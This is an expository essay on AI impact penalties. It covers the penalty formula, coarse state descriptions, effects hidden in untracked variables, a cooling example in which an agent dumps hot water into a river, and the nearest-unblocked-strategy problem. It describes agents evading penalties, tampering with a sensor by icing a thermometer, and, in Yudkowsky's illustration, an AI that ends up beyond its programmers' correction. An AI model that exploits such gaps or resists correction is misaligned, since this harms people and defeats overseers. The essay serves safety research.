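# Large real-world effects hidden in variables an impact measure does not track

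## Impact penalties and the state descriptions they read

An impact penalty is a deduction from an AI system's reward that grows with how much the system changes the world. Researchers proposed it mainly for agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to favour behaviour that earns more. The reward usually covers the task and little else. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the standard example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands on the quickest route. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward does not depend on the vase.

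A designer can penalize a robot for breaking a vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or gouge the walls, and the designer would have to think of each of these beforehand. *low impact*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, adds that such a list goes out of date because it misses whatever the system later becomes able to affect. Graders of software agents have the same difficulty. According to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), they often cannot anticipate extras such as an unrequested item in a shopping cart, because a scoring rubric does not list every way a task can go wrong.

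A designer who penalizes change in general needs less foresight. Knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot's job is painting or cleaning, so the same penalty might work for many tasks. Unplanned changes may also be bad on average, since people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

Recent language-model agents still cause unwanted side effects in office software. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made a change the user had not authorized, such as answering a customer's email and then commenting on a linked internal ticket. The rate was 8.4% without the tasks where the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question before acting. Checking only whether the agent met the user's goal would miss most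 of these changes, since 12.8% of the runs that met the goal included one.

### The formula

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the general idea as

U = u − μR

Here U is the total the agent tries to maximize, and u is its task score. R is the impact measure, a number representing how much the agent's behaviour changes the world compared with some reference course of events. The penalty weight μ sets how much impact counts against the task score, and the product μR is the impact penalty.

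In a made-up example with the same robot, u ranges from 0 to 1. The straight route scores 1.00 but breaks the vase, while a detour scores 0.98 and breaks nothing. R is 1 if the vase breaks and 0 otherwise, so the detour totals 0.98 whatever μ is. When μ is 0.1, the straight route totals 0.90 and the robot takes the detour. When μ is 0.01, the straight route totals 0.99, so the robot takes it and breaks the vase.

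Armstrong and Levinstein want the utility u to have an upper limit that the agent can get close to without much difficulty. If u had no limit, an agent told to make paperclips could offset the penalty for any amount of damage by making enough paperclips. With a limit of 1, a plan whose impact exceeds 1/μ scores below zero whatever it achieves, and the agent would do better to do nothing. The penalty R has no upper limit, so that further impact always adds to the penalty. This guarantee is attractive, but it limits only the impact that R measures.

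Setting μ is also difficult. One could start with μ so large that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent starts to act. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe, because nobody knows how wide the useful range is. A million small reductions might change nothing, and the next might take the agent from doing nothing to acting dangerously, skipping the useful range entirely.

### What goes into R

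The formula does not specify R. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits R into a baseline, which is the reference course of events, and a measure of deviation from that baseline. Both require a state description, the list of features the impact measure uses to represent the world.

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. Other people also change the world, so an agent penalized for differences from this baseline may interfere with what they do. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. With this baseline, two of the three deviation measures they tried led the agent to take the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it.

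Comparing with a world in which the agent does nothing fixes that problem but creates a different bad incentive. In another toy environment, the agent earned reward for lifting a vase off a belt. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so a rescued vase counted as a deviation. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoided this with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this baseline can still miss side effects. If an agent driving on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling the coffee itself. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which the AI was never successfully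 switched on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine a start signal with a tiny chance of failing in transmission.

The deviation measure turns the gap between the actual world and the baseline into a number. A crude version gives a penalty of 0 if the agent could still get back to the baseline state and 1 if it could not. The penalty reaches its maximum at the first irreversible act, so the agent receives the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

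Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability as a repair. It compares what the agent can still reach from its present state with what it could have reached from the baseline. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states. Pushing a box into a corner, where nobody can get it out, therefore receives a larger penalty than pushing it aside.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, measures impact using goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. The penalty adds up how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue each of them, compared with doing nothing. Gains count as well as losses, partly so that an agent is penalized for avoiding shutdown.

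The two ideas remain in use. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes its measure, which concerns how many goals humans can attain, as a hybrid of them. Researchers disagree about whether a penalty that measures abilities still depends on its state description. Relative reachability has an upper limit because it averages numbers between 0 and 1, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein's R was meant to be unbounded. If u also has a maximum of 1 and μ is below 1, the gain in u could exceed the penalty for even the worst outcome.

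### Why the description has to be coarse

Armstrong and Levinstein explain why an impact measure can't simply track every physical change in the world. Everything an agent does or refrains from doing rearranges particles, and the differences compound over time. Some of these differences hardly matter, such as the atoms of the US president sitting slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been. But a complete physical description would include them all, so no world with the AI switched on would match any world with it off, and harmless plans would register as enormous changes along with the harmful ones.

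Their remedy is coarse-graining. They choose a set of variables, write V_w for the values those variables take in a world w, and treat two worlds v and w as the same whenever V_v = V_w. They suggest variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and they think a superintelligent AI would require millions or billions of them. Differences that show up in none of the variables no longer count. Coarse-graining is meant to discard information, and a penalty would be useless without it.

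Choosing which information to discard is hard, even if the description keeps only large, visible objects. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) discusses an AI that works out that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. People do not judge importance by mass, so a description has to reflect what they do care about. *low impact* makes the same point about any list of variables, since deciding which ones matter is a complicated value judgment.

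Designers may not keep control over how fine or coarse an impact penalty's features are. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an advanced system might benefit from changing its own feature representation to predict better.

### From a room to a number

Several steps separate the world from the number R, and each one loses information. The physical state of the robot's room includes everything in it, down to the current in each wire. The robot's camera turns that state into an image, which doesn't show the inside of a closed cupboard or an invisible gas leaking from a pipe. Software then sorts the image into objects and rounds off their positions, which discards a hairline crack in the vase. The last step keeps only the features that the designer has named. Naiff and Goel write these as functions φ₁ to φ_N,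 each of which takes a state and returns a number, for instance 1 for an intact vase and 0 for a broken one. These values form a feature vector Φ(s), and R is some measure of the distance between Φ(s) and the baseline's feature vector.

Each step maps many different inputs to the same output, and later steps cannot recover the lost differences. If two rooms produce the same image, no processing of that image can tell them apart. Even if the images differ, the rooms may still end up with the same state description because the software rounds off positions or the designer leaves the relevant feature off the list.

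An agent also has a world model, an internal picture of how things work that it uses to predict the results of its actions. With a good one, it may infer the gas leak from a smell sensor or the age of the pipe, and so recover some of what the camera missed. But this inference doesn't affect the penalty unless gas is among the named features.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of living cells grow and die by simple rules. The game has billions of possible states, but the agent observed only a window of 25 by 25 cells around itself. A neural network, trained on what the agent saw during 100,000 steps of random wandering, reduced this window to a single number. That number was the only auxiliary reward, so the penalty depended on how each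 action changed the agent's ability to increase it. The experimenters scored damage by how much the agent disturbed patterns of green cells, but the network was given no information that green cells mattered.

In office software, the named features can be database entries. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) scores web-browsing agents on the state of the server behind the page. Each task lists the entries that must change and the state that must not. An agent told to mark five unread invoice emails as read fails if it marks only four, or if it marks all five and one unrelated message. *Task Success Is Not Enough* records each change as a tool, an action, a target, the fields modified and whether the change reached anyone outside the workspace. It does not record how much harm the change did. Both papers test finished work and add no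 penalty to the agent's reward, but their tests need a state description just as a penalty does. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) does add a penalty to the reward, based on a weighted distance from the starting state, computed over every listed variable except those the agent is supposed to be controlling.

### The 2016 warning

Amodei and colleagues noted early on that penalties on change "may be very sensitive to the representation of the state" and to the metric used to compute distance. Their example is a spinning fan. The state of the room changes constantly if it includes the position of the blades, but stays the same if it records only that the fan is on, even though the physical events are identical.

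The SafeLife results support this on a small scale. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested their penalty by compressing the agent's view with either the trained network or a random projection, which reduces a blurred version of the view to one number using arbitrary weights. On one task, the agent using the trained network did 27.8% of the damage done by an agent with no penalty, while the one using the random projection did about as much damage as another unpenalized agent, trained by a different method. On a task where new cells kept appearing at random, the random projection also worked well, cutting damage by 48%. The penalty formula was the same throughout, so how well a description works seems to depend on the environment, and I doubt anyone could have predicted that pattern from the formula.

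State descriptions can also fail for reasons unrelated to compression. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. A kilogram of oxygen and a kilogram of poison incur the same penalty because the measure does not include toxicity. If the most productive reaction with the least waste happens to give off mostly poison, the agent has every reason to choose it. Raising the penalty weight μ does not help much, since a weight large enough to rule out the poison also shuts down the plant. Every usable description omits something, so it matters what happens to the changes it leaves out.

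## What makes an effect hidden

Suppose an impact measure tracks only a building's indoor temperature, electricity use and noise. One course of events leaves a nearby river at 15°C, and another leaves it at 30°C with the fish dead. If all three readings are the same in both cases, the measure assigns the same penalty to both. The river's warming is a hidden effect, meaning a large change in untracked features with little or no change in tracked ones.

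The notation of Armstrong and Levinstein makes this exact. Worlds with the same tracked values V_w form one cell. Since nobody knows for certain which world a plan will lead to, they compare probabilities. One of their impact measures is

R = max over w of | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |

where X means that someone successfully switched the AI on and ¬X that they did not. For each cell, one asks how much likelier or less likely the world is to end up there because the AI is running, and R is the largest such gap. The AI's plan affects R only through the probabilities of the cells. Two plans that give every cell the same probability therefore have the same R, even if one leads to the best world in each cell and the other to the worst.

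V does not vary within a cell, so calling a difference there "large" requires another standard, which has to be what people care about. Nobody can tell from the penalty alone which of the ignored differences are serious.

Someone with a fuller description of the world could have predicted a hidden effect, so the definition excludes large effects that nobody could have foreseen. In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein want this to count as low impact, since all sorts of minor events could have swung the result.

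Some definitions exclude certain effects by design. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats an agent's actions as risks to price, as an insurer would. Under its definition, an action has a side effect only if it alters the prospects of a component that the contract designates, such as a ledger, a database or a legal commitment, and the agent cannot freely undo the change at once. Damage to anything else does not count as a side effect, which is sensible for a contract because it has to state what it covers.

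### Where the feature goes missing

An agent uses its world model to predict the effects of its actions and is penalized for those effects according to an impact measure. A feature can be missing from either the model or the measure. Naiff and Goel treat predicting what an action will do and choosing an impact measure that reflects what people care about as separate problems. Where the feature is missing affects both how the agent can use the omission and what would fix it.

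If a feature is missing from the world model, the agent cannot foresee damage to it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes a general form of this problem, state aliasing, in which an agent's internal state is the same for different situations. Poor sensing or compression can cause it, as can failing to combine observations from different times. Reward and safety can also require different representations, so a model that works well for the task may lack the information needed to compute a safety penalty.

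A satellite planner in *An intelligent satellite must do nothing well* (2026) had this problem. Letting the satellite drift between viewpoints halved its fuel use, from 6.8 to 3.4 metres per second (engineers measure fuel by the change in velocity it provides). But the planner's map contained only fixed grid points. When the satellite drifted between two of them, the planner still placed it at the last point it had been sent to and planned the next move from there. The satellite entered forbidden zones in 32.5% of episodes. Another agent was penalised for collisions during training, but it could not distinguish safe drifts from unsafe ones. The penalty made it more careful only by making it give up drifting almost entirely. It chose to drift in 1.3% of decisions and used 12.6 metres per second.

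A feature can also be in the world model but not in the penalty. The agent then predicts that the river will warm, but the prediction has no effect on R. The agent can knowingly use the gap only in this case, because it has already predicted the damage when it chooses its action. Better sensors would not help, because they would make the prediction more accurate but the penalty would still not depend on it.

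Finally, the feature may be in both places but have the wrong value. An agent that expects the river to warm by half a degree, when it will warm by 15, receives too small a penalty. Strictly speaking, the river's temperature is a tracked feature here, but an observer would still see heavy damage and a low penalty. More data or a better model can correct the estimate, and the existing penalty will then work as intended. The satellite planner had partly this problem, since its map could not represent where it was and it therefore misjudged the risk of a collision.

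An agent may learn to cause damage that it cannot foresee. Trial and error favours the behaviour with the highest total score, and unforeseen damage does not lower that score if the penalty omits it.

### Seeing an effect and knowing that it is bad

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that its makers have carefully tested for obeying traffic rules and yielding to pedestrians. The car drives through a puddle without slowing down and soaks someone on the pavement. Driving fast through puddles is the best policy for a car that minimizes travel time.

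Their survey classifies side effects partly by whether the agent can observe them fully, partially or not at all, which depends on its sensors and state representation. If a car drives through a puddle and splashes a pedestrian, a rear camera might record the whole splash. At night the car might detect the puddle but not its depth, and if the pedestrian is behind a parked van it might detect nothing. An agent can also observe an effect without recognizing it as undesirable. A robot may see that it has scratched a wall and keep scratching walls because it has no information that scratches are bad.

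The survey attributes the splash to the limited scope of the car's model, which does not account for how unpleasant it is to be splashed. This explanation covers both a car that cannot predict where the water will go and one that predicts it perfectly but has no reason to slow down. Only the first car needs better physical predictions, but the survey can describe both in the same way because its "model" sometimes includes the reward as well as the agent's predictions.

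A car can learn to avoid splashing people without seeing a splash if someone outside it reports the harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues explain that the car may then only need to observe the conditions that lead to the splash, here a puddle with a pedestrian nearby. An agent that has to identify side effects by itself needs much broader knowledge of the world. Reports are harder to use when the car is unsure of its surroundings, because it has to spread each report over several situations it might have been in. Reports attached to the same uncertain estimate of its situation may also contradict one another.

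Impact penalties usually come without such reports. According to the survey, methods that measure deviation from a baseline rely heavily on the agent's state representation, which may include only the features relevant to its task. The survey's table lists relative reachability as suited to observable side effects. The 2020 version had no such restriction for attainable utility preservation, but the version that Saisubramanian and colleagues published in *AI Magazine* in 2021 lists it as needing observable effects too.

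### A building that needs cooling

A penalty can lead an agent to choose a harmful plan that it would not otherwise choose. In this made-up example, an agent has to cool a building and has three options. Running the chillers earns a task reward of 10 and has a tracked impact of 4, because the machines are noisy and use a lot of electricity. Dumping the building's hot water in a river earns 9 and has a tracked impact of 1. It also severely harms the river, but the impact measure does not track that harm. Doing nothing earns 0 and has no impact. The totals below come from U = u − μR.

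| Penalty weight μ | Chillers (10 − 4μ) | River (9 − μ) | Nothing | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | Chillers |
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 8.9 | 0 | Chillers |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 0 | River |
| 3 | −2 | 6 | 0 | River |
| 8 | −22 | 1 | 0 | River |
| 10 | −30 | −1 | 0 | Nothing |

Using the river scores higher than running the chillers when 9 − μ is greater than 10 − 4μ, which happens once μ passes 1/3. It scores higher than doing nothing until μ reaches 9. With no penalty, or a weight below 1/3, the agent runs the chillers. Any weight between 1/3 and 9 makes it use the river instead, which does severe harm.

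Setting the weight cautiously makes matters worse here. If the operator starts with a very large μ and lowers it, the agent stays idle until μ falls below 9, then starts dumping hot water in the river. An operator who watched only the tracked features would see a cool building and very little impact, and might well stop lowering μ. If the river plan had a tracked impact of 0 instead of 1, no weight would be large enough to prevent it.

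Listing the river's temperature would solve the problem. Suppose the warming raises the river plan's tracked impact from 1 to 1 + h. If h is at least 3, the river plan has at least as much tracked impact as the chillers and earns less, so the agent won't prefer it at any weight. If h is 20, the agent runs the chillers for any μ below 2.5 and does nothing above that.

The example works only if the harmful plan earns nearly as much reward as the harmless one while disturbing the tracked features less. If dumping the water had been as noisy as running the chillers, the penalty would not have favoured it. How often real tasks offer such a plan is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on how widely the agent searches.

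### Failures that look similar

An agent under an impact penalty can do damage through hidden effects or for other reasons. A hidden effect comes from a fault in the deviation measure or in the state description that the measure uses. Fixing the baseline or the weight, the other two design choices that Lindner and colleagues list, does not remove it.

When the weight is too low, the penalty includes the damage but is too small to stop the agent from causing it. A larger weight saved the vase from the robot, but in the cooling example, raising the weight μ from 0.1 to 1 makes the agent dump hot water into the river. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation and replaces the fixed weight with one that the system adjusts as it runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Such a guarantee can cover the river only if someone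 counts the warm water as a violation. Even then, if the procedure only raised μ after every violation, the agent would keep dumping hot water until μ passed 9 and the cooling stopped.

A bad baseline can hide a change in a variable that the penalty tracks. Suppose the river's temperature is on the list, and the penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, looking one minute ahead. The agent opens a valve, and the hot water takes an hour to reach the river. The river is still cold after one minute, so the agent is not penalized. From then on, doing nothing also leaves the valve open, so there is still no difference to penalize. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this kind of stepwise baseline, partly to avoid penalizing an agent repeatedly for the effects of a single action. Looking further ahead would catch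 the warming here. In the table's example, neither looking further ahead nor changing the baseline would help, because the river's temperature is not on the list.

In the cooling example, no one tampers with a sensor, and every reading is correct. Tampering would require the agent to interfere with the measurement. For example, if a thermometer in the river supplied the tracked feature, the agent could pack it in ice and go on dumping hot water.

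Whether tampering counts as a hidden effect depends on how the designer defines the feature. Armstrong and Levinstein define the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange as the output on a particular wire. In a world without the exchange, the wire might carry blank signals or noise, which they accept because the variable only has to sort worlds into cells. But if an AI shut down the exchange and fed plausible numbers into the wire, this feature would not change, so the tampering would strictly be a hidden effect. They acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI could set the variables to any values it chose, and they intend the penalty to catch the AI before it reaches that point.

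### Means and by-products

The agent in the cooling example gains nothing from a warm river and would do just as well if the hot water vanished. Researchers who study agents have used causal models, which are diagrams of what affects what, to make this distinction between intended effects and side effects precise.

*Agent Incentives* (2021) introduced the instrumental control incentive, which exists when an agent can influence its utility through a particular variable. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain it by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable, and the other has all the remaining effects. The incentive exists if changing the first copy changes the agent's utility. In their example, Mr Jones decides whether to run a sprinkler. He has an instrumental control incentive on the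 greenness of the grass, but not on the weather, because he cannot affect it even though he would like to.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, writes the condition for a variable W as

E[U_{W_d}] ≠ E[U]

for every optimal policy. W_d is the value W would have taken if the agent had made some other decision d, and U_{W_d} is the agent's utility when W has that value and the agent's actual decision still has all its other effects. In the cooling example with μ at 1, the agent dumps the water and totals 8. Give the river the temperature it would have had under the chillers and change nothing else, and the total is still 8, so there is no instrumental control incentive on the river. If the noise and electricity use take their chiller values instead, R rises from 1 to 4 and the total falls to 5. The agent does have an instrumental control incentive on those.

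Carey adds the impact incentive, which covers effects of either kind. It exists when every optimal policy leaves a variable more than some threshold away from where a baseline policy would have left it. If doing nothing leaves the river at 15°C and the agent's best plan leaves it at 30°C, there is an impact incentive on the river's temperature for any threshold below 15 degrees. In a causal diagram, an instrumental control incentive requires a chain of arrows from the decision through the variable to the utility, but an impact incentive can exist whenever the decision affects both the variable and the utility, even by separate routes.

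A system can cause a hidden effect because the effect helps it earn reward, or by accident. Carey discusses a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Users' opinions affect what they click on, and emotional users may be easier to predict, so the system can gain by changing opinions. An impact penalty that did not track opinions would not reduce this incentive. The system might also change opinions by accident, if the most persuasive posts happen to be the ones people already want to see.

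The two kinds call for different remedies. For effects that are a means to reward, one proposal is a path-specific objective, which calculates the reward as if the sensitive variable had not responded to the agent. A recommender would be rewarded for the clicks users would have made if it had not changed their opinions, so it would gain nothing by changing them. This would not protect the river, because the agent's reward already doesn't depend on it.

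A test for intention also misses by-products. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes a definition on which an agent intends to influence a variable if it would not mind choosing another policy were the effect guaranteed to happen anyway. If the river were certain to warm whatever the agent did, then with μ at 1 the chillers would still total 6 and dumping 8, so the agent would still dump the water. By this definition, the agent does not intend to warm the river, even though it knows that it is doing so.

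*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) includes accidental side effects among the incentives for influence. It notes that leaving them out assumes accidents are generally more innocuous than direct influence. Accidental damage can be just as severe until it is repaired, though the assumption has some merit because the agent is likely to resist a repair less. If the building's owners installed a pond to cool the water before it reached the river, the agent would lose nothing and would have no reason to interfere, whereas a recommender that benefits from changing opinions would lose from any measure that protected them.

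Whether an effect is a means or a by-product can also depend on how someone draws the diagram. Carey considers a Q-learner, a program that learns to estimate each action's reward and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole program is the agent and reward is its goal, it can have an instrumental control incentive on the future state of its surroundings. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest estimate, the same influence on the future is a side effect. The program behaves identically under both descriptions, and its influence may be just as finely tuned to its goal.

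Carey points out that adding a variable to an impact penalty gives the agent an instrumental control incentive to keep that variable near its baseline value. The penalty is meant to do this, but it also gives the agent a reason to favour any plan that keeps the tracked variables near their baselines. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Noise and electricity use are such proxies in the cooling example. An agent with a reason to keep them low will go on warming the river, although it has no incentive to make the river warm.

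## Why planning agents find unpenalized plans

The cooling agent chose among three plans, and one of them happened to escape the penalty. An agent acting in the real world has far more plans than its designers could list. In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that such an agent will tend to find the harmful plans its designers forgot to penalize.

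Suppose an agent scores every plan it can think of, and plan X gets the highest score. The designers object to X, so they add a penalty P that they hope covers everything bad about it. The agent then picks the plan that scores highest after the penalty, which Yudkowsky labels X′. Whatever made X score well will probably make similar plans score well too, so X′ is likely to differ from X just enough to avoid P. Such a plan is called the nearest unblocked strategy. The agent can find it without being hostile or even knowing that anyone wanted to stop it.

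In the simplest case, a hypothetical delivery robot's score rises with its speed up to 40 kilometres an hour and falls after that. Its designers heavily penalize any speed above 30, so the robot drives at exactly 30, the highest-scoring speed that avoids the penalty. This is fine if 30 is safe, but if the danger starts at 20, the robot drives at the most dangerous speed it can without being penalized. If the robot could also score well by handing its parcels to a drone, the penalty might make it do that instead. The new plan will often be close to the old one, but it can also be very different.

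### Patching an AI that maximizes happiness

Yudkowsky's main illustration is an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined over states of the brain. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, its programmers give it more computing power. It then understands the world better, and its options now include giving people heroin. The programmers notice the plan before the AI carries it out and subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin to humans. Several more rounds of new plans and patches follow.

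| What the programmers penalize | What the AI plans next |
|---|---|
| The AI giving people heroin | Give them cocaine |
| The AI giving people any drug on the schedule of prohibited drugs | Invent a drug that is not on the schedule |
| The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people | Build a separate system to administer heroin |
| Any machine forcing heroin on people | Pay humans to administer it |
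| Anyone giving people happiness drugs against their will | Run advertisements for voluntary heroin use |
| AIs persuading people to use drugs | Help landladies with the garbage again |

The AI now seems to behave well. It keeps improving until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. It then finds that it can instead alter people's brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates, and look after the twitching bodies. Nobody administers a drug, so none of the penalties applies.

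In several rounds, the AI finds the new plan because it has become more capable. A period without problems after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch covers the right things, since the agent may not have thought of a way around it yet. Broader patches also cause new problems. For example, when the programmers penalize giving people drugs against their will, they have to add an exception so that the AI won't try to close the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals.

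The programmers in the story have some advantages. They can see the AI's plans in advance, and until the end it neither deceives them nor stops them from changing its goal. Yudkowsky allows that things might turn out all right if the AI kept checking new plans with its users indefinitely, though he wouldn't want to rely on it. He also chose every loophole, and his programmers never reconsider the goal, so the story can't be used to estimate how often this would happen, which depends on the agent and its surroundings.

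### When patches fail and when they hold

Yudkowsky expects the problem when the agent is searching, the domain is too rich for anyone to check every alternative, and nobody has given the agent an exact definition of what people value.

The search is usually over consequences. If heroin leads to the goal and someone blocks heroin, another drug may lead there too. The search needn't be skilful. Yudkowsky imagines an early chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If its programmers forbid that, it may well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reasons. Reinforcement learning seems to involve this kind of search even when the agent does no explicit planning, since trial and error is itself a search. A program that follows a fixed script doesn't search, so if someone deletes a line of the script, the program has no other way to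 reach the same end.

Patching works in tic-tac-toe. Suppose a designer penalizes a program for playing in the centre, which lies on four of the eight winning lines. The designer can check the eight remaining squares and confirm that none lies on as many, since each corner lies on three and each square in the middle of an edge lies on two. The program then plays another square, and the patch will hold however capable the program becomes.

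This is true only of tic-tac-toe as a mathematical game. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a universe containing only the board and two players, with the rules of the game as its laws of physics. Real games take place in a larger world. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists other ways to win at chess, such as annoying the opponent, bribing them with candy, drugging them, moving pieces while they look away, or sabotaging the cameras to make it look as if the opponent cheated.

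*Rich domain*, a related entry on the Alignment Forum, defines a domain as rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that people cannot search it for all of the best strategies and cannot easily use its known mechanics to rule out particular outcomes. The entry ranks real-world tic-tac-toe as richer than logical go, although go is a far harder game.

By this standard, almost any agent that deals with people or the internet works in a rich domain. Physical connection alone doesn't make a domain rich. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon, but Arbital treats this pull as useless for control because an AI presumably couldn't isolate its effects. Some researchers hope to restrict an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, until its domain becomes narrow again, but they would also need to know that they had succeeded.

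If designers could state exactly what they value, one instruction, to do X but not in any low-value way, would block all the bad plans. Chess has a goal that can be stated this exactly. People can't say in general which moves are winning, but checkmate has an exact definition, so nobody has to correct a chess program's play one position at a time. Most real goals have no such definition. The word "poisonous" covers an extremely complicated set of molecules, and a person who says "nothing poisonous" may not notice how much the listener has to fill in.

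Human behaviour gives the argument some support. When a law forbids a profitable practice, people who care only about the letter of the law often move to a similar practice that barely complies. Yudkowsky concedes that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for algorithms, but the example shows that the pattern occurs in at least some agents that meet his conditions. He concludes that designers should give an AI a conservative set of permitted strategies instead of only forbidding particular ones. Such an agent would be less useful, because it could not use a good plan that nobody had thought to permit.

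### Eurisko and the tournament rules

In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, used a program called Eurisko to design fleets for a wargame, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. He had written Eurisko to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. Players of the game spent an imaginary trillion credits each on futuristic warships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko's fleet won the American national tournament in 1981. The organizers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

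*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes some of Eurisko's tricks. Players normally brought fighters to the battle on a carrier. Eurisko designed fighters with just enough equipment to get there by themselves, which they then threw away. The organizers banned these fighters for 1982. The rules also required each fleet to keep some of its tonnage behind the lines as fuel tenders. If the tenders were warships, they could swap places with damaged ships at the front, so the organizers made swapping slower. According to Lenat, the rule changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one of the new ones, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

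The self-sinking ship is fairly similar to the swap, since both got a damaged ship out of the other ships' way. The fleets as a whole fit the pattern less well. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* that the main ships of the 1981 fleet were slow and heavily armoured, while most of those in the 1982 fleet were very fast and had no armour. This change looks more like the robot switching to the drone than driving at the speed limit. But the program did carry over some general rules of thumb, including one that favoured near-extreme designs.

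The organizers had built a detailed mathematical model of the game and concluded from it that the best fleet would have about 20 enormous ships. Eurisko's winning fleet in 1981 had 96 ships. Lenat thought that any hundred-page model of the real world was bound to be incomplete, and that Eurisko benefited from having no common sense about what a fleet should look like.

One of the loopholes Eurisko found came from rounding. A hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. An impact measure that rounds its variables could have similar gaps.

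It is less clear how much of this Eurisko did by itself. Lenat looked through its results every morning, removed rules that seemed invalid or undesirable, and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and the program 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. He also said the program had come up with all the innovative designs. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* argues that even 40% is probably too generous to Eurisko, and that Lenat won by using it as a simulation tool. The case is therefore weak evidence about autonomous AI, but it is better evidence about patching, because the organizers' repairs failed to stop a determined search through a complicated set of rules, whoever was directing it.

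### Leaks in the definition of impact

An impact penalty is meant to escape this cycle by penalizing change in general. But someone still has to define change, and if the definition misses some changes, the penalty becomes one very broad patch. According to *low impact*, the new best plan may resemble the old one but fall into some weird special case that the definition doesn't count as an impact.

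The formula U = u − μR gives the value of such a leak. If a plan has a tracked impact of 4, a variant that shifts all of it onto untracked features gains 4μ, which is 0.4 points of task reward at μ = 0.1 and 12 points at μ = 3. The agent will choose the variant if it loses less task reward than that. Raising μ makes plans that actually limit their impact score better relative to plans that do tracked damage, but it also increases the gain from every leak.

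Listing the river's temperature fixed the cooling example partly because the agent had only three options. Suppose the agent can also pump the hot water into the ground, for a task reward of 8.9 and a tracked impact of 1.1. This ruins the local wells, which are not on the list. With an impact weight of 1 and 20 points of impact added for warming the river, the river plan totals −12, the chillers total 6, and pumping the water underground totals 7.8, so the agent pumps it underground. If the designers then add groundwater to the list, the agent may send the water into the sewers instead.

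Patching can still succeed if the alternatives get worse quickly enough. At this weight, the agent will run the chillers once every plan that uses a remaining leak scores less than 6 in total, and a building may have a limited number of easy places to put its heat. The designers only have to find the gaps that let a plan score higher than the harmless one. That set can grow as the AI becomes more capable, so a list that was long enough during testing may later be too short.

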